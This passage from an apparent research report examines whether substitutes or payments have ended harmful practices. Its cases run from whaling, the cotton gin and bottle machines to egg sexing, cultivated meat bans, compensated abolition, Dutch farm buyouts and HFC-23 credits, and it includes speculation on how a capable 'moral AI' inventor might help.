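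The sociologist Richard York rejects the legend altogether in "Why Petroleum Did Not Save the Whales" (2017). According to Resilience's summary of his essay, most of the killing happened after kerosene was introduced. Steam and diesel ships could catch fast species such as blue and fin whales, an exploding harpoon made them easier to kill, and factory ships processed the carcasses at sea. Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko (2014), in *Emptying the Oceans*, estimate that whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales in the twentieth century. That included 761,523 sperm whales, more than three times the estimate for the nineteenth century.

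Demand for whale oil also shifted to new uses. Chemists learned to harden it into margarine, and in the mid-1930s it supplied 37% of the fat in British margarine. Kerosene had taken the lighting market, and the price table shows that whale oil had halved in price since the 1860s, which may be one reason such uses became attractive. York concludes more generally that firms usually deploy technologies "to increase profits, not to conserve resources".

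York is clearly right about the numbers, but kerosene lamps did not cause the later slaughter. Coal powered the first modern whaling ships, and the demand for margarine made with whale oil had nothing to do with lighting. Kerosene replaced whale oil only as a source of light, so people still hunted whales for other uses.

In *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice*, Messinger and Trembath accept the twentieth-century figures but argue that substitutes also ended the second hunt, because governments could ban whaling once industry no longer needed it. They write for the Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for technological solutions to environmental problems. The International Whaling Commission, founded in 1946, failed to restrain its members for decades. A Gulf Oil chemist patented a way of treating synthetic sperm oil in 1939, and by 1971 lubricant makers were reporting replacements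 that performed as well as sperm oil at a similar price. The main American laws followed in 1972 and 1973, and the worldwide moratorium, agreed in 1982, began in 1986.

The United States had already put sperm whales on its endangered list in 1970, which restricted imports of their oil, so lubricant makers in 1971 had a legal reason to look for replacements. One speaker at the same 1971 meeting warned that few of the new products matched all of sperm oil's qualities. Our World in Data's *Global whaling peaked in the 1960s* attributes the decline in whaling to scarcer whales, cheaper substitutes and the moratorium. That seems the fairest reading, because substitutes made a ban tolerable, but some hunting was still profitable enough to make one necessary. A few countries, including Japan, Norway and Iceland, still hunt whales.

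### The cotton gin

Eli Whitney patented his cotton gin in 1794. It removed the seeds from short-staple cotton, the kind that grew well across most of the American South, and did in an hour what had taken a worker days by hand. Enslaved people did much of that handwork, so someone who looked only at this step might have expected the machine to reduce the demand for slaves.

Suppose a bale of cotton takes 10 units of labour to grow and pick and another 10 to clean, and the cotton gin cuts the cleaning to 1. Each bale now takes 11 units instead of 20. But cotton has become cheaper to produce, so planters grow more of it, and if output rises by a factor of more than 20/11, or about 1.8, they need more labour than before. American production rose from a few thousand bales in 1790 to about 4 million in 1860, more than a thousandfold. The number of enslaved people rose from about 700,000 to nearly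 4 million over the same period.

Historians have qualified the familiar story that slavery was dying until Whitney's cotton gin revived it. Angela Lakwete's *Inventing the Cotton Gin* (2003) shows that planters already used older roller gins, and that Whitney's machine was one step in a longer development. British spinning mills created the demand for cotton, and the seizure of Native American land supplied the fields. The enslaved population would probably have grown without cotton, since most of its growth came from births, but the cotton boom raised the price of enslaved people and drove a domestic trade that moved around a million of them to the Deep South.

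A second dispute concerns picking, which nobody mechanised on a large scale until the 1940s. The amount an enslaved worker picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862. The economic historians Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode attribute this mainly to better varieties of cotton, while Edward Baptist attributes it to systematic torture. If Olmstead and Rhode are right, another labour-saving innovation made slavery more profitable. On Baptist's account, planters met growing demand by treating people worse. Neither explanation suggests that better farming technology was about to end slavery, which was abolished through war and a constitutional amendment in 1865.

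### Bottle machines and glasshouse boys

In American glassworks, a labour-saving machine reduced child labour. Skilled men had blown bottles by hand while boys held the moulds and carried the hot glass to the ovens, often on night shifts. In 1880 children made up 5,658 of the industry's 24,177 workers, or 23%. In 1903 Michael Owens perfected a fully automatic bottle machine that gathered, shaped and released the glass without blowers or mould boys, at a small fraction of the old labour cost. By 1919 fewer than 2% of the industry's workers were children.

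In 1913 the National Child Labor Committee, the leading American campaign against child labour, reportedly credited the machine with doing more than its own efforts at legislation. But the decline began before the machine, and children's share of the workforce was already down to about 13% in 1899. Several states also set age limits or banned night work while the machines were spreading. However, a 1999 study by the economist Carolyn Moehling compared states and found that minimum-age laws did little to explain the fall in child labour between 1880 and 1910. Her result covers child labour generally, but it is consistent with the committee's judgement.

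The machine may have changed the payoffs for opponents of reform as well as for the people doing the wrong. Pennsylvania's glassmakers had secured an exemption that let boys work at night by arguing that the industry could not run without them, and the state did not repeal it until 1915. A manufacturer with automatic machines did not need that argument and could gain from a law that burdened rivals who lacked them.

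Unlike Whitney's gin, Owens's machine did the boys' entire job, so factories didn't need more boys when bottles became cheaper and Americans bought many more of them. Some competitors bought semi-automatic machines, which were more like the gin because they replaced skilled blowers but still needed boys to serve them. Even Owens's machine ended the need for children in only one industry, and a family that depended on a son's wages could send him to a mill or a mine instead.

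### Sexing eggs before they hatch

Breeders have developed separate types of chicken for eggs and for meat. Males of the egg-laying type fatten too slowly to be worth raising, so hatcheries kill them on their first day, usually with gas or a grinder. Hatcheries worldwide kill an estimated 6 to 7 billion a year. Some people consider this a grave waste of life, while others see little wrong with a quick death.

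The substitute is a machine that determines an embryo's sex in the egg, so that the hatchery can discard the males before they hatch. Some machines draw a drop of fluid and test it for hormones or DNA. Others shine light through the shell to detect feather colour, or use magnetic resonance imaging. Whether this removes the harm depends on when an embryo can feel pain. German law allows hatcheries to destroy embryos only up to the twelfth day of incubation.

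Eggs from hens sexed in this way went on sale in Berlin in 2018, but they remained a small part of the market while the old method was legal. Sexing costs more than killing chicks, though only by a cent or two per egg. Wider adoption came through the law. In 2019 Germany's Federal Administrative Court held that economic interest alone did not justify killing the chicks, but it let hatcheries continue until a practical alternative was available. Germany, whose hatcheries had been killing about 45 million chicks a year, banned the practice from the start of 2022. France followed in 2023 with some exceptions, and Italy passed a ban to take effect at the end of 2026.

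By early 2025 the non-profit Innovate Animal Ag estimated that more than a quarter of the European Union's laying hens came from sexed eggs. Eggs from such hens first reached shops in the United States, which has no ban, in 2025. American producers are relying on customers who will pay a little extra, so their progress will show how far the substitute can spread without a law.

The German ruling resembles Pleasants's account of slavery. The court treated the killing as excusable only while no workable alternative existed, so the invention changed what the law could require. The case also fits the rule that restrictions should be necessary, because officials had a substitute before they banned the old practice.

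### Conditions for success

A substitute can end a practice only if people choose it and their choice reduces the total harm. That gives four conditions:

1. **It serves the same want.** If it meets only part of the want, people will keep the old practice for the rest.
2. **It costs less in full.** The comparison has to include new equipment, lost skills and lost status as well as the price. A strong conviction can make up for a small extra cost, because people switch once *g* falls below *m*.
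3. **It does not raise total demand for the harmful practice.** Total harm is the harm per unit of output multiplied by the number of units, and a technology that lowers the first can raise the second. A substitute can also cheapen the old product until it finds new uses.
4. **Those who profit from the old practice cannot block it.** They may lobby against it, tax it or forbid it, unless they can profit from the change themselves.

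The four cases score as follows, with whaling divided into lamp oil and the hunt as a whole:

| Case | Same want | Cheaper in full | No added demand for the harm | Not blocked | Enough without a ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whale oil in lamps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whaling as a whole | Only in part | Eventually | No | Mostly | No |
| Cotton gin | One task only | Yes, for that task | No | Yes | No |
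| Bottle machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Probably |
| Egg sexing | Yes | No, slightly dearer | Yes | Mostly | Not so far |

The cotton gin meets the fourth condition only because it did not threaten slaveholders. The real substitute for slavery was wage labour, which slaveholders resisted with laws, censorship and finally an army.

Technology was clearly enough to end the use of whale oil for lighting, and probably enough to end child labor in bottle-making. It did not end the wider practice by itself in any of the four cases. Whaling continued for other products, slavery ended by force, children worked in other industries, and most of the world's hatcheries still kill male chicks. Four famous cases are not a fair sample, and they may leave out practices that disappeared without anyone recording a moral victory. Still, they are evidence against assuming that a good invention will usually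 be enough.

### What a better inventor could change

A far more capable inventor could help most by lowering costs. Egg sexing costs a cent or two too much per egg to meet the second condition, and a cheaper machine would close that gap. A moral AI could also work much faster. A patented synthetic substitute for sperm oil existed more than thirty years before lubricant makers widely adopted replacements, and whalers killed hundreds of thousands of sperm whales in the meantime.

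An AI could also choose its inventions for their moral effects, which Whitney and Drake did not. People have done this with the contraceptive pill. Hopster and colleagues describe how the campaigner Margaret Sanger's organisation and the philanthropist Katherine McCormick funded the research behind it in the 1950s, because they wanted women to be able to have sex without risking pregnancy. A similarly motivated AI might have foreseen that the cotton gin would create demand for pickers, and held it back until it also had a machine that could pick cotton.

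Even a perfect cotton-picking machine might not have freed the people who picked cotton. Their owners could have sent them to mines, sugar plantations or factories. If the machine had lowered the price of enslaved people, buyers who could not afford them before might have entered the market, much as margarine makers took up cheap whale oil. To end slavery this way, the AI would have needed a better machine for every kind of work that a person can be forced to do.

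A machine that made forced labour worthless would have destroyed the wealth slaveholders held in enslaved people, whom they valued at around 3 billion dollars in 1860. Slaveholders would have had a strong reason to ban the machine while they still controlled their state governments. Improving the machine would not have solved that problem, but its inventor might have offered them a share of the profits, as New Bedford's whaling families got from gas. No machine would have satisfied an owner who wanted mastery over other people for its own sake.

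## Cultivated meat as a present-day test

Producers grow cultivated meat from animal cells, without raising or slaughtering a whole animal. It is probably the clearest current attempt to replace a contested practice with a substitute, and nobody yet knows whether it will succeed.

People disagree about whether eating meat is wrong. Critics think the suffering and early death of farmed animals matter a great deal, whatever their species. Some defenders reply that animals lack the moral standing that would make killing them wrong, and others object to cruel farming but not to meat. Cultivated meat is an informative test whoever is right, because it is meant to replace something that most people enjoy and see no reason to give up. Mortazavi (2026), in *Meat Is Dead*, cites a survey in which more than 80% of people ate meat in 18 of 21 countries, and an estimate that people slaughtered 83 billion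 land animals for meat in 2022.

### How it is made

A producer takes a small sample of cells from an animal or an embryo, stores them in a cell bank, multiplies them, harvests them and turns them into food.

Most animal cells can divide only a limited number of times. Producers therefore look for a cell line that keeps dividing, so that one sample can supply many batches without anyone taking more cells from the animal. The cells must also grow while floating in liquid, although muscle cells normally cling to a surface. Good lines can take years and millions of dollars to develop.

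The liquid, called the growth medium, contains sugars, amino acids, fats, vitamins and salts, and usually some proteins that keep the cells healthy and prompt them to divide. Early researchers relied on fetal bovine serum, which comes from the blood of unborn calves. The serum is expensive, and a product that needed it would still depend on slaughter. Several firms now use a medium with no animal ingredients.

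The cells multiply in a bioreactor, a tank that keeps them warm, stirred and supplied with oxygen. It has to be sterile, because bacteria grow much faster than animal cells and can ruin a batch.

Cultivated meat at harvest is closer to a paste than a steak. AgFunderNews' *Cultivated meat deep dive* describes several ways of giving it texture. BlueNalu, which makes tuna, adds plant and algal oils and shapes the mixture on equipment similar to a pasta maker's. SuperMeat moves its chicken cells to a second set of bioreactors, where a different medium makes them mature into muscle and fat.

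### Where the cost arises

The culture medium is the largest operating expense, according to the *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026) from the Good Food Institute (GFI), a non-profit that promotes the industry. GFI reports that several firms announced medium costing $0.20 a litre or less in 2025, a fall of more than 99% in a few years. They cut the cost mainly by buying food-grade ingredients instead of pharmaceutical ones and by removing expensive proteins such as albumin.

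If a kilogram of cells takes 20 litres of medium, the medium costs $400 at $20 a litre and $4 at $0.20 a litre. Steven Finn, an investor, told AgFunderNews that ordinary chicken costs about a dollar a pound on a good day, or about $2.20 a kilogram. At $0.20 a litre, the medium would cost less than the chicken only if a kilogram of cells needed less than 11 litres.

Factories are the other large expense. Believer Meats built one in North Carolina for $154 million, with capacity for more than 10,000 tons a year. Spread over ten years at full output, the construction cost would add less than $2 to the cost of each kilogram, before interest. At a tenth of full output, it would add ten times as much, so a firm needs many customers before its price can fall.

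In the best-known independent cost study, the chemical engineer David Humbird (2021) estimated that a large plant could produce cell mass for $37 a kilogram if it fed the cells in batches, or $51 if it replaced the medium continuously. Cells grow more slowly as their waste builds up, oxygen is hard to supply evenly in a very large tank, and keeping the plant sterile is expensive. Humbird concluded that cheaper medium and more efficient cells were both necessary, but even together would not be enough to displace ordinary meat.

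Later projections are lower. In *Nature Food*, Pasitka and colleagues (2024), one of whom had founded Believer Meats, projected that chicken from a continuous process would cost about $6.20 a pound. Aleph Farms, an Israeli firm, cites an analysis it commissioned that puts its beef at $6.45 a pound, but GFI says the analysis leaves out too much detail to be easily verified.

| Estimate | Dollars per kilogram |
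|---|---|
| Humbird, continuous process | 51 |
| Humbird, batches | 37 |
| Aleph Farms, beef | 14 |
| Pasitka and colleagues, chicken | 14 |
| Ordinary chicken, on Finn's figure | 2 |

The figures for cultivated meat are all projections for large-scale production. Humbird may have been too pessimistic about equipment costs, since the Australian firm Vow says its custom-built 20,000-litre bioreactor cost 80% less than a standard one. But GFI acknowledges that nobody published a new peer-reviewed cost model in 2025 and that the true cost remains hard to determine.

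Shop prices are also little help in estimating what a kilogram of cultivated meat would cost. Opeyemi reports in *Lab-Grown Meat Is Hitting Grocery Shelves* that Mission Barns sold packs of eight meatballs for $13.99 at a California grocer on a single day in November 2025, but the meatballs were made of plant protein mixed with cultivated pork fat.

### The industry in 2026

Investors have largely lost patience with cultivated meat. GFI counts $73.9 million raised in 2025, down from $139 million in 2024, while AgFunderNews reports a rise from $55 million to $82.6 million. Both 2025 totals are less than a tenth of the 2021 peak, which AgFunderNews puts at $989 million.

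Believer Meats filed for bankruptcy within weeks of getting permission to operate its new factory, and Meatable, another well-funded firm, closed in the same month. A competitor, Upside Foods, has since bid $50 million for Believer's factory, about a third of what it cost to build.

Regulators have been more encouraging. GFI lists Singapore, the United States and Australia as places where firms can sell cultivated meat. By February 2026 Singapore had approved three products and the United States five, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Where countries stand on cultivated meat regulation in 2026* (2026). The European Union had approved none. Approval has not led to many sales, though. GFI found only three firms that sold cultivated meat consistently through 2025.

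Vow's plant in Sydney is the largest now operating. At its 20,000-litre scale, it can make up to a few hundred tons of cultivated quail a year, around a millionth of the more than 350 million tonnes of meat the world produces. The earlier calculation about delay assumed a substitute that shrank a harmful practice by a tenth, a fifth or a half each year. Thirteen years after the first cultivated burger, cultivated meat's effect on meat eating is too small to measure, and Mortazavi cites a forecast that world meat output will grow by 41 million tonnes by 2032.

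Firms that need a profit also tend to start with the wrong products, if the aim is to spare animals. Finn thinks bluefin tuna makes commercial sense because it is scarce and expensive, while chicken does not because it is cheap. Vow sells quail foie gras to restaurants for much the same reason. But most land animals that people slaughter are chickens. A moral AI that did not need a return on its money could begin with chicken and sell it at a loss.

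### Bans on the substitute

Eight American states, home to roughly a fifth of the country's people, now ban the sale of cultivated meat. Florida and Alabama passed their bans in 2024, and Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska followed in 2025. Those bans have no end date. *8 States Now Ban Lab-Grown Meat* (Ojo) reports that Indiana's ban runs until June 2027, Texas's until September 2027 and South Dakota's until June 2031. Offenders in South Dakota can face a $500 fine, 30 days in jail or both.

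Florida law forbids anyone to produce cultivated meat commercially, stock it for sale, sell it or distribute it, according to Mondaq's *Lab-Grown Meat Meets The Supremacy Clause*. Federal regulators had cleared Upside Foods' chicken, and the company sued over the ban. In March 2026 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the law. According to National Law Review's *11th Circuit Holds that Florida Ban on Cultivated Meat Not Preempted* (2026), the court held that federal poultry law overrides state rules about how a plant operates, but not bans on the finished product. The court drew on earlier decisions upholding state bans on horsemeat, so precedents that had helped end the slaughter of horses for food also helped keep meat made without slaughter off the market.

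Upside also argues that Florida is unconstitutionally obstructing trade between states, and this broader challenge is still before the district court, according to Fusaro's *Upside Loses One Battle Against Florida Ban on Cultured Meats*. Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026) predicts that the appeals court's position will embolden other states.

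Italy banned cultivated meat in 2023 and Hungary has since done the same, although the European Commission found Hungary's measure unjustified. Austria's government has committed to opposing EU approval of cultivated meat. In March 2026, EU negotiators agreed to stop producers of meat alternatives, including cultivated meat, from using words such as "chicken" and "bacon".

These bans are coercion in the sense used throughout this report, because a firm that sells an otherwise approved product faces fines or jail. Cultivated meat forces nobody to do anything, but its opponents can still use force to stop it. Germany instead banned the old practice, prohibiting hatcheries from killing male chicks once machines could determine a chick's sex in the egg. Whether an invention leads to a ban on the old practice or the new one depends on who has more political influence, and livestock farmers have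 a great deal.

Florida's agriculture commissioner, who owns a farm, openly argued that the ban would protect farmers from an influx of manufactured meat, according to WLRN's *Appeals court upholds Florida’s ban on lab-grown meat* (2026). Governor Ron DeSantis presented it as resistance to a "global elite" that wanted to force people to eat meat from a petri dish. He described the product as coercive even though his own state was threatening sellers with prosecution. A moral AI should expect the same suspicion, and with more reason, because it would be a powerful outsider trying to end a practice that people value.

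Informing shoppers is a different purpose from protecting farmers' incomes, and labels can do it with less restriction than a ban. A ban is necessary only if the aim is to keep cultivated meat from competing. Virginia has required clear labels since July 2026. WTKR's *Lab-grown meat* reports that farmers and cattlemen asked for that law and said they could accept cultivated meat on the market if buyers knew what it was. Consavage Stanley, Koivusaari and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the U.S. Regulatory and Legislative Landscapes for Cell-Cultivated Meat and Seafood*, count 21 states with labelling laws.

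Firms sell very little cultivated meat even in the states that allow it, so the bans do not explain why it is scarce today. They would matter more if the price fell sharply, because a low price alone could not win customers in Texas or Italy. A moral AI could sell elsewhere, wait for neighbours to become curious, and make its case to legislators. Smuggling the product in or overriding the legislature would abandon the gentle route and confirm what DeSantis said about it.

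### Whether equal price and taste would be enough

Many supporters of meat substitutes assume that people will switch once a substitute matches meat on price, taste and convenience. In a 2023 review for the research group Rethink Priorities, Jacob Peacock concluded that this is probably false for plant-based meat and that most current consumers would still eat mainly animal meat, because social and psychological factors also shape what people eat. He warned that the evidence was too limited for a precise estimate.

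In a survey experiment, Ellen Van Loo, Vincenzina Caputo and Jayson Lusk (2020) asked Americans to choose between beef, two plant-based burgers and a lab-grown one. At equal prices, 72% of those who chose a product chose beef and 5% chose the lab-grown burger. Most still chose beef when the alternatives were half price. The choices were hypothetical, and probably few respondents had tasted cultivated meat.

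Records of real purchases avoid that problem. Zachary Neuhofer and Lusk (2022) followed American households that bought plant-based meat and found that 86% also bought ground meat. Their purchases of ground meat did not fall after they first tried the alternative. In Germany, the supermarket chain Lidl cut the prices of its vegan range in 2023 to match those of its animal products, and later reported a rise in sales of more than 30%. That is a large response, but if the range had held 2% of the market, its share would have risen to about 2.6%.

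Current plant-based products don't taste quite like meat, so none of this shows what would happen if the taste were identical. Researchers in Singapore tested that case. As GFI describes the experiment, everyone ate ordinary chicken nuggets, but some participants believed the nuggets were plant-based or cultivated. Participants accepted the "cultivated" nuggets less readily than the others. When the researchers also explained the benefits of cultivated meat, acceptance rose to about the level of ordinary chicken.

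So identical taste is not enough by itself, and part of the gap comes from what people believe they are eating. The encouraging part of the result is weaker evidence than it looks, because approving of a free nugget in a study is easier than buying cultivated meat every week. An Australian survey that GFI cites found that 69% of people would not be willing to eat cultivated meat regularly.

Sales of a substitute also overstate the harm it prevents. Suppose shoppers buy 100 cultivated burgers, and 80 of those would otherwise have been beef. Demand for beef falls by 80 burgers, which lowers its price, and other people respond by eating more. The share of the fall in demand that becomes a fall in production is

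*s* / (*s* + *d*),

where *s* is the percentage by which farmers cut output when the price falls by 1%, and *d* is the percentage by which shoppers increase their purchases. If *s* is 1 and *d* is 0.5, the share is two-thirds, and farmers produce about 53 fewer burgers. Lusk and colleagues (2022) modelled this kind of effect for plant-based meat, and estimated that a 10% cut in its price would reduce American cattle production by only about 0.15%.

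There are good reasons to expect more from cultivated meat than from plant-based products. It is real meat, so people who identify as meat eaters have less to give up. Its likely buyers also eat meat already, so most of its sales would probably replace meat from farmed animals. In a survey of four European countries, 43% of people with no plans to eat less meat said they would try it, compared with 3% of those who had stopped eating meat. Peacock's conclusion is also about *current* consumers. Hopster and colleagues argued that a cheap alternative can lead people to reconsider a practice they had never questioned, and an experiment that lasts an afternoon would not detect that change.

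Food manufacturers, rather than shoppers, may decide whether cultivated meat replaces farmed meat. A great deal of meat goes into sausages, nuggets and ready meals, whose manufacturers choose ingredients largely by cost and reliability. Fork & Good, an American firm, sells its cells to such manufacturers rather than trying to win over diners. If cultivated pork became the cheapest ingredient, it could quickly displace a lot of farmed pork. But manufacturers would have to disclose this on the label, at least in states with labelling laws, and some customers would then object. A moral AI could not avoid those objections by hiding the ingredient, because a method that works only while people don't know about it fails public health ethicists' requirement of openness.

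The data are too limited to predict how much conventional meat a cheap, identical product would replace.

### What better science would not remove

Better science could plausibly make cultivated meat cheaper, improve its texture and allow production at scale. Growing cells with less medium, building cheaper tanks and reliably producing structured tissue are engineering problems, and an AI far more capable than human inventors might solve them quickly. It could also pay for the first large factories, which private investors are now reluctant to fund.

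Safety evidence can only partly resolve distrust of cultivated meat. In the same European survey, 51% of people feared long-term health risks, but 68% said they would trust the European food safety regulator's judgement. Good evidence should reassure many of them, though evidence about long-term effects takes time to collect. A dietitian told WTKR that she could neither approve nor disapprove of cultivated meat because there are no human data yet. People who distrust whoever is behind the product are harder to persuade with data, and they may trust an AI's safety studies least of all.

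Technical improvements do less to address objections based on identity. Mortazavi thinks economic protectionism is the main motive for the American bans, but she also finds deeper anxieties about nature, tradition, class and masculinity. A rancher's son who associates beef with his family's way of life wants more than the meat itself, so even a molecule-for-molecule copy would serve only part of that want. Such associations do change, but usually over years and through other people's example.

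As cultivated meat gets cheaper and tastier, more farmers could lose their farms, which gives them a stronger reason to seek a ban. One way around this is to let them share in the new business, as New Bedford's whaling families did with gas. A Dutch-led consortium has a €2 million grant to install cultivated meat production on a working farm. If that works, some farmers may see the bioreactor as another source of income. Others will have debts on barns that nobody needs, and they will keep fighting the product unless someone compensates them for their losses.

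## Paying people to stop

One way to deal with livestock farmers who fight cultivated meat is to buy them out. Money can also end a practice that has no good substitute, if the people doing it would rather have the money.

With *g* again standing for what a person gains by keeping a practice, and *m* for the pull of her conscience against it, she will accept a payment *p* to stop if

*p* > *g* − *m*.

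If *g* is 10 and *m* is 3, the payment must be more than 7 to stop her. It also has to go to the person who decides, since paying a plantation's overseer won't free people its owner means to keep. And it has to depend on conduct that someone can check, or people will take the money and carry on.

The payer usually cannot tell who would have stopped anyway. Suppose 100 people each accept €1 million, and 60 of them were about to quit. The payer has spent €100 million to change the behavior of 40 people, or €2.5 million per person. A well-informed AI could make offers only to those 40, though the other 60 would soon learn to hide their plans to quit.

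### Compensated abolition

The best-known payment to wrongdoers is the £20 million that Parliament granted in the *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833* to the people "entitled to the Services of the Slaves". This was about 40% of the British government's annual spending, or roughly £25 for each of some 800,000 enslaved people. The money went to estate owners and investors. The National Archives' *The 1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims* includes owners' complaints about the compensation process.

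The enslaved people received no compensation. Children under six became free at once. Everyone else could be required to work for their former owner as an "apprentice" for four to six years, unpaid for three quarters of the working week, according to King's Collections. Their unpaid labour therefore covered part of the cost of their freedom. Parliament ended apprenticeship early, in 1838.

The Slavery Abolition Act 1833 was coercive, however generous its terms, because owners could not turn down the money and keep their slaves. It abolished slavery in the colonies it covered from 1 August 1834. The payment influenced Parliament, where dozens of members had money in slavery and could have delayed a law that ruined them. Compensation can therefore make a ban possible, but the optimistic argument requires that it end wrongdoing without coercion.

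Abraham Lincoln tried a voluntary version in 1862, offering federal money to any state that would gradually abolish slavery. He pressed the slave states still in the Union to accept, and calculated that freeing everyone enslaved in Delaware, at $400 each, would cost less than half a day of the Civil War. No state accepted. Delaware had fewer than 1,800 enslaved people, so the value of their labour can hardly explain Delaware's refusal. Many white voters also wanted to preserve the racial order that slavery supported, and would not give it up for money.

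### Buying out Dutch farmers

The Dutch government wanted to reduce the nitrogen that manure releases onto protected nature reserves. In 2023 the European Commission approved €1.47 billion for two voluntary schemes to buy out livestock farmers. One was open to farms above a local pollution threshold, and the other offered better terms to the heaviest polluters. Farmers could refuse, and those who accepted did not have to agree that keeping animals is wrong.

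Van der Werf, Splinter and colleagues (2026) evaluated the schemes in *Doeltreffendheid en doelmatigheid van geselecteerde stikstofbronmaatregelen*. A farmer who signs receives 20% of the money in advance. He then has a year to remove his animals and manure, surrender most of his production rights (the tradable permits that limit how many animals Dutch farmers keep) and have his environmental permit withdrawn or changed. Inspectors visit to check that the animals and manure have gone. The farmer is permanently banned from keeping the same kind of animal anywhere in the European Union.

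By mid-October 2025 the schemes stood as follows:

| | General scheme | Heaviest polluters |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for lost production capacity | 100% of value | 120% of value |
| Applications | 666 | 907 |
| Agreements signed | 456 | 563 |
| Animals gone and rights surrendered | 235 | 377 |
| Extra fall in ammonia per eligible farm | 1.5–3.8% | 11.9–18.2% |

Van der Werf and colleagues estimated the extra fall in ammonia by matching eligible farms with similar ineligible farms and comparing their emissions. The percentages look small partly because they average over all the matched eligible farms, most of which did not take part. They are provisional and leave out eligible farms that had no good match. A third scheme, for goats, rabbits and other smaller sectors, had no detectable effect. Cals and Velthof (2026), in *Broeikasgasreductie als gevolg van de Lbv-regelingen*, expect the three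 schemes together to cut greenhouse gases from Dutch barns and manure stores by about 4.5%.

The payments changed what some farmers did, but many recipients were near the end of their careers. More than half of the participants were over 55, and farmers without a successor were more likely to join. Advisers who guided farmers through the process said most participants brought their exit forward by a few years at most. Dutch farm numbers were already falling by about 3% a year over the long run, according to *Overwegingen bij een brede beëindigingsregeling veehouderijsectoren*. Van der Werf and colleagues add that some farmers may have delayed quitting in order to be paid, since the government announced the general scheme in 2020 and did not close it until the end of 2023.

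Farmers refused for several reasons. Prices for eggs, milk, meat and production rights had risen, so *g* was higher than when officials designed the schemes. The lifelong ban on restarting deterred others. Advisers reported that pig, poultry and calf farmers tended to calculate the finances, while dairy farmers gave more weight to their bond with the land and the animals. Christian Democrat members of the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, said that a considerable number of farms withdrew after court rulings in December 2024 made it almost impossible to keep part of their old permits. According to a minister's letter to the Tweede Kamer, 960 grants were still standing in January 2026.

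The schemes were voluntary, but some farmers signed because they expected tighter rules, or because banks would not lend to a farm with an uncertain future. One told his adviser that he hardly dared admit anymore that he kept calves. An offer is easier to accept when the alternative is getting worse, and the same government that made this offer might also tighten the rules.

### Cash and therapy in Liberia

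Paying people to stop robbing is harder, because robbers have no permits to hand in. *Reducing Crime and Violence* (Blattman, Jamison and Sheridan, 2017) reported a trial with 999 young men in Monrovia, Liberia, who were involved in crime and violence. A draw gave half of them eight weeks of group therapy, which taught them to control anger, plan ahead and think of themselves as ordinary members of society. Most of the facilitators were former fighters or criminals. A separate draw gave half the men $200 in cash, so there were four groups: therapy, cash, both and neither.

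Blattman, Chaskel and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Reduces Crime and Violence over Ten Years*, interviewed 833 of the men about a decade later. The table gives the difference, in standard deviations, from the group that got neither, on an index of theft, drug selling, fighting and similar behaviour. A minus sign means less crime and violence.

| | One month | One year | Ten years |
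|---|---|---|---|
| Cash only | −0.08 | +0.13 | −0.08 |
| Therapy only | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.20 |
| Both | −0.31 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

None of the differences for men who got only cash was statistically significant. Men who got both treatments reported about half as many thefts and robberies after ten years as men who got neither. Nearly all the improvement came from the quarter who had been most violent and criminal at the start. The whole package cost $530 per man.

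The $200 was not conditional on giving up crime, so it was not a payment to stop. Most recipients started small businesses, which raised their incomes for a few months and then mostly failed because of theft, seizure by the authorities, illness or bad weather. Blattman and colleagues suggest that cash helped after therapy because men who could feed themselves and dress decently without stealing had time to practise a different way of living. That fits the results after one year, but after ten years the difference between therapy alone and therapy with cash is too small to be sure that the money added anything.

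All of these results are self-reported. When Liberian researchers spent several days getting to know a sample of the men, their conclusions matched the survey answers about 80% of the time, and the men had under-reported sensitive behaviour only slightly. The trial supports combining money with something that changes the person, but it provides little evidence about whether a robber would keep a bargain to stop robbing.

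### Credits for destroying a gas

A payment can also increase the harm it is meant to end. The Clean Development Mechanism, created under the Kyoto Protocol, let projects in developing countries earn credits for cutting greenhouse gases. Firms in rich countries bought the credits and could then emit more.

HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The Oeko-Institut, a German research institute, gives its warming effect as 11,700 times that of carbon dioxide, so a plant that burned one tonne could earn 11,700 credits. In 2004 the Oeko-Institut warned that the credits would bring in about $4.50 for every kilogram of refrigerant, more than twice what the refrigerant cost to make. A plant could therefore profit from making refrigerant that nobody wanted in order to burn the HFC-23.

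The rules limited how much gas a plant could claim credits for, but some plants treated the limit as a target. The campaign group EIA (2010) reported that several plants produced, year after year, the amount of refrigerant that qualified for credits. Two plants made HFC-23 at a lower rate when they could not earn credits for it and raised the rate once they could. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, also found that plants generated significantly less of the gas in periods when they could not claim credits. Other parts of the rules gave too little credit for real reductions, which may have offset much of the damage across the whole scheme, but plants still had a perverse incentive to produce more of the gas.

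The simplest fix was EIA's proposal to pay only what it cost to incinerate the gas at every plant, which would have been far cheaper. A plant that only breaks even on destroying its waste has no reason to make more of it. The Dutch schemes had a different safeguard. A farmer sold his production rights once and could not start again, while the refrigerant plants could sell the same service every year.

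### Justice and new wrongdoing

Paying a slaveholder to free his slaves rewards the wrong person. The people he enslaved have a better claim to the money, and a neighbour who refused to own slaves gets nothing.

A defender of payment can compare it to a ransom. Parents who pay a kidnapper do not concede that he had a right to their child, and nobody thinks they should leave the child with him to avoid enriching him. Parliament, however, described slave owners as "entitled" to people's services, and it made the injustice worse by giving the enslaved nothing. A moral AI could avoid both mistakes by compensating victims first and saying plainly that the wrongdoers had no right to what they were giving up. Payment would still be somewhat unfair to the decent neighbour, but that seems worth accepting if it would free people years earlier than any other permissible means. The victims' own opinion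 of the bargain should count for a great deal.

But paying people to stop a wrong can encourage it, as paying ransoms encourages kidnapping. Some people may start so that they can be paid to stop, and those already involved may do more, as the refrigerant plants did. The usual remedy is to pay only those who were already involved by a past cut-off date, and to pay them only once.

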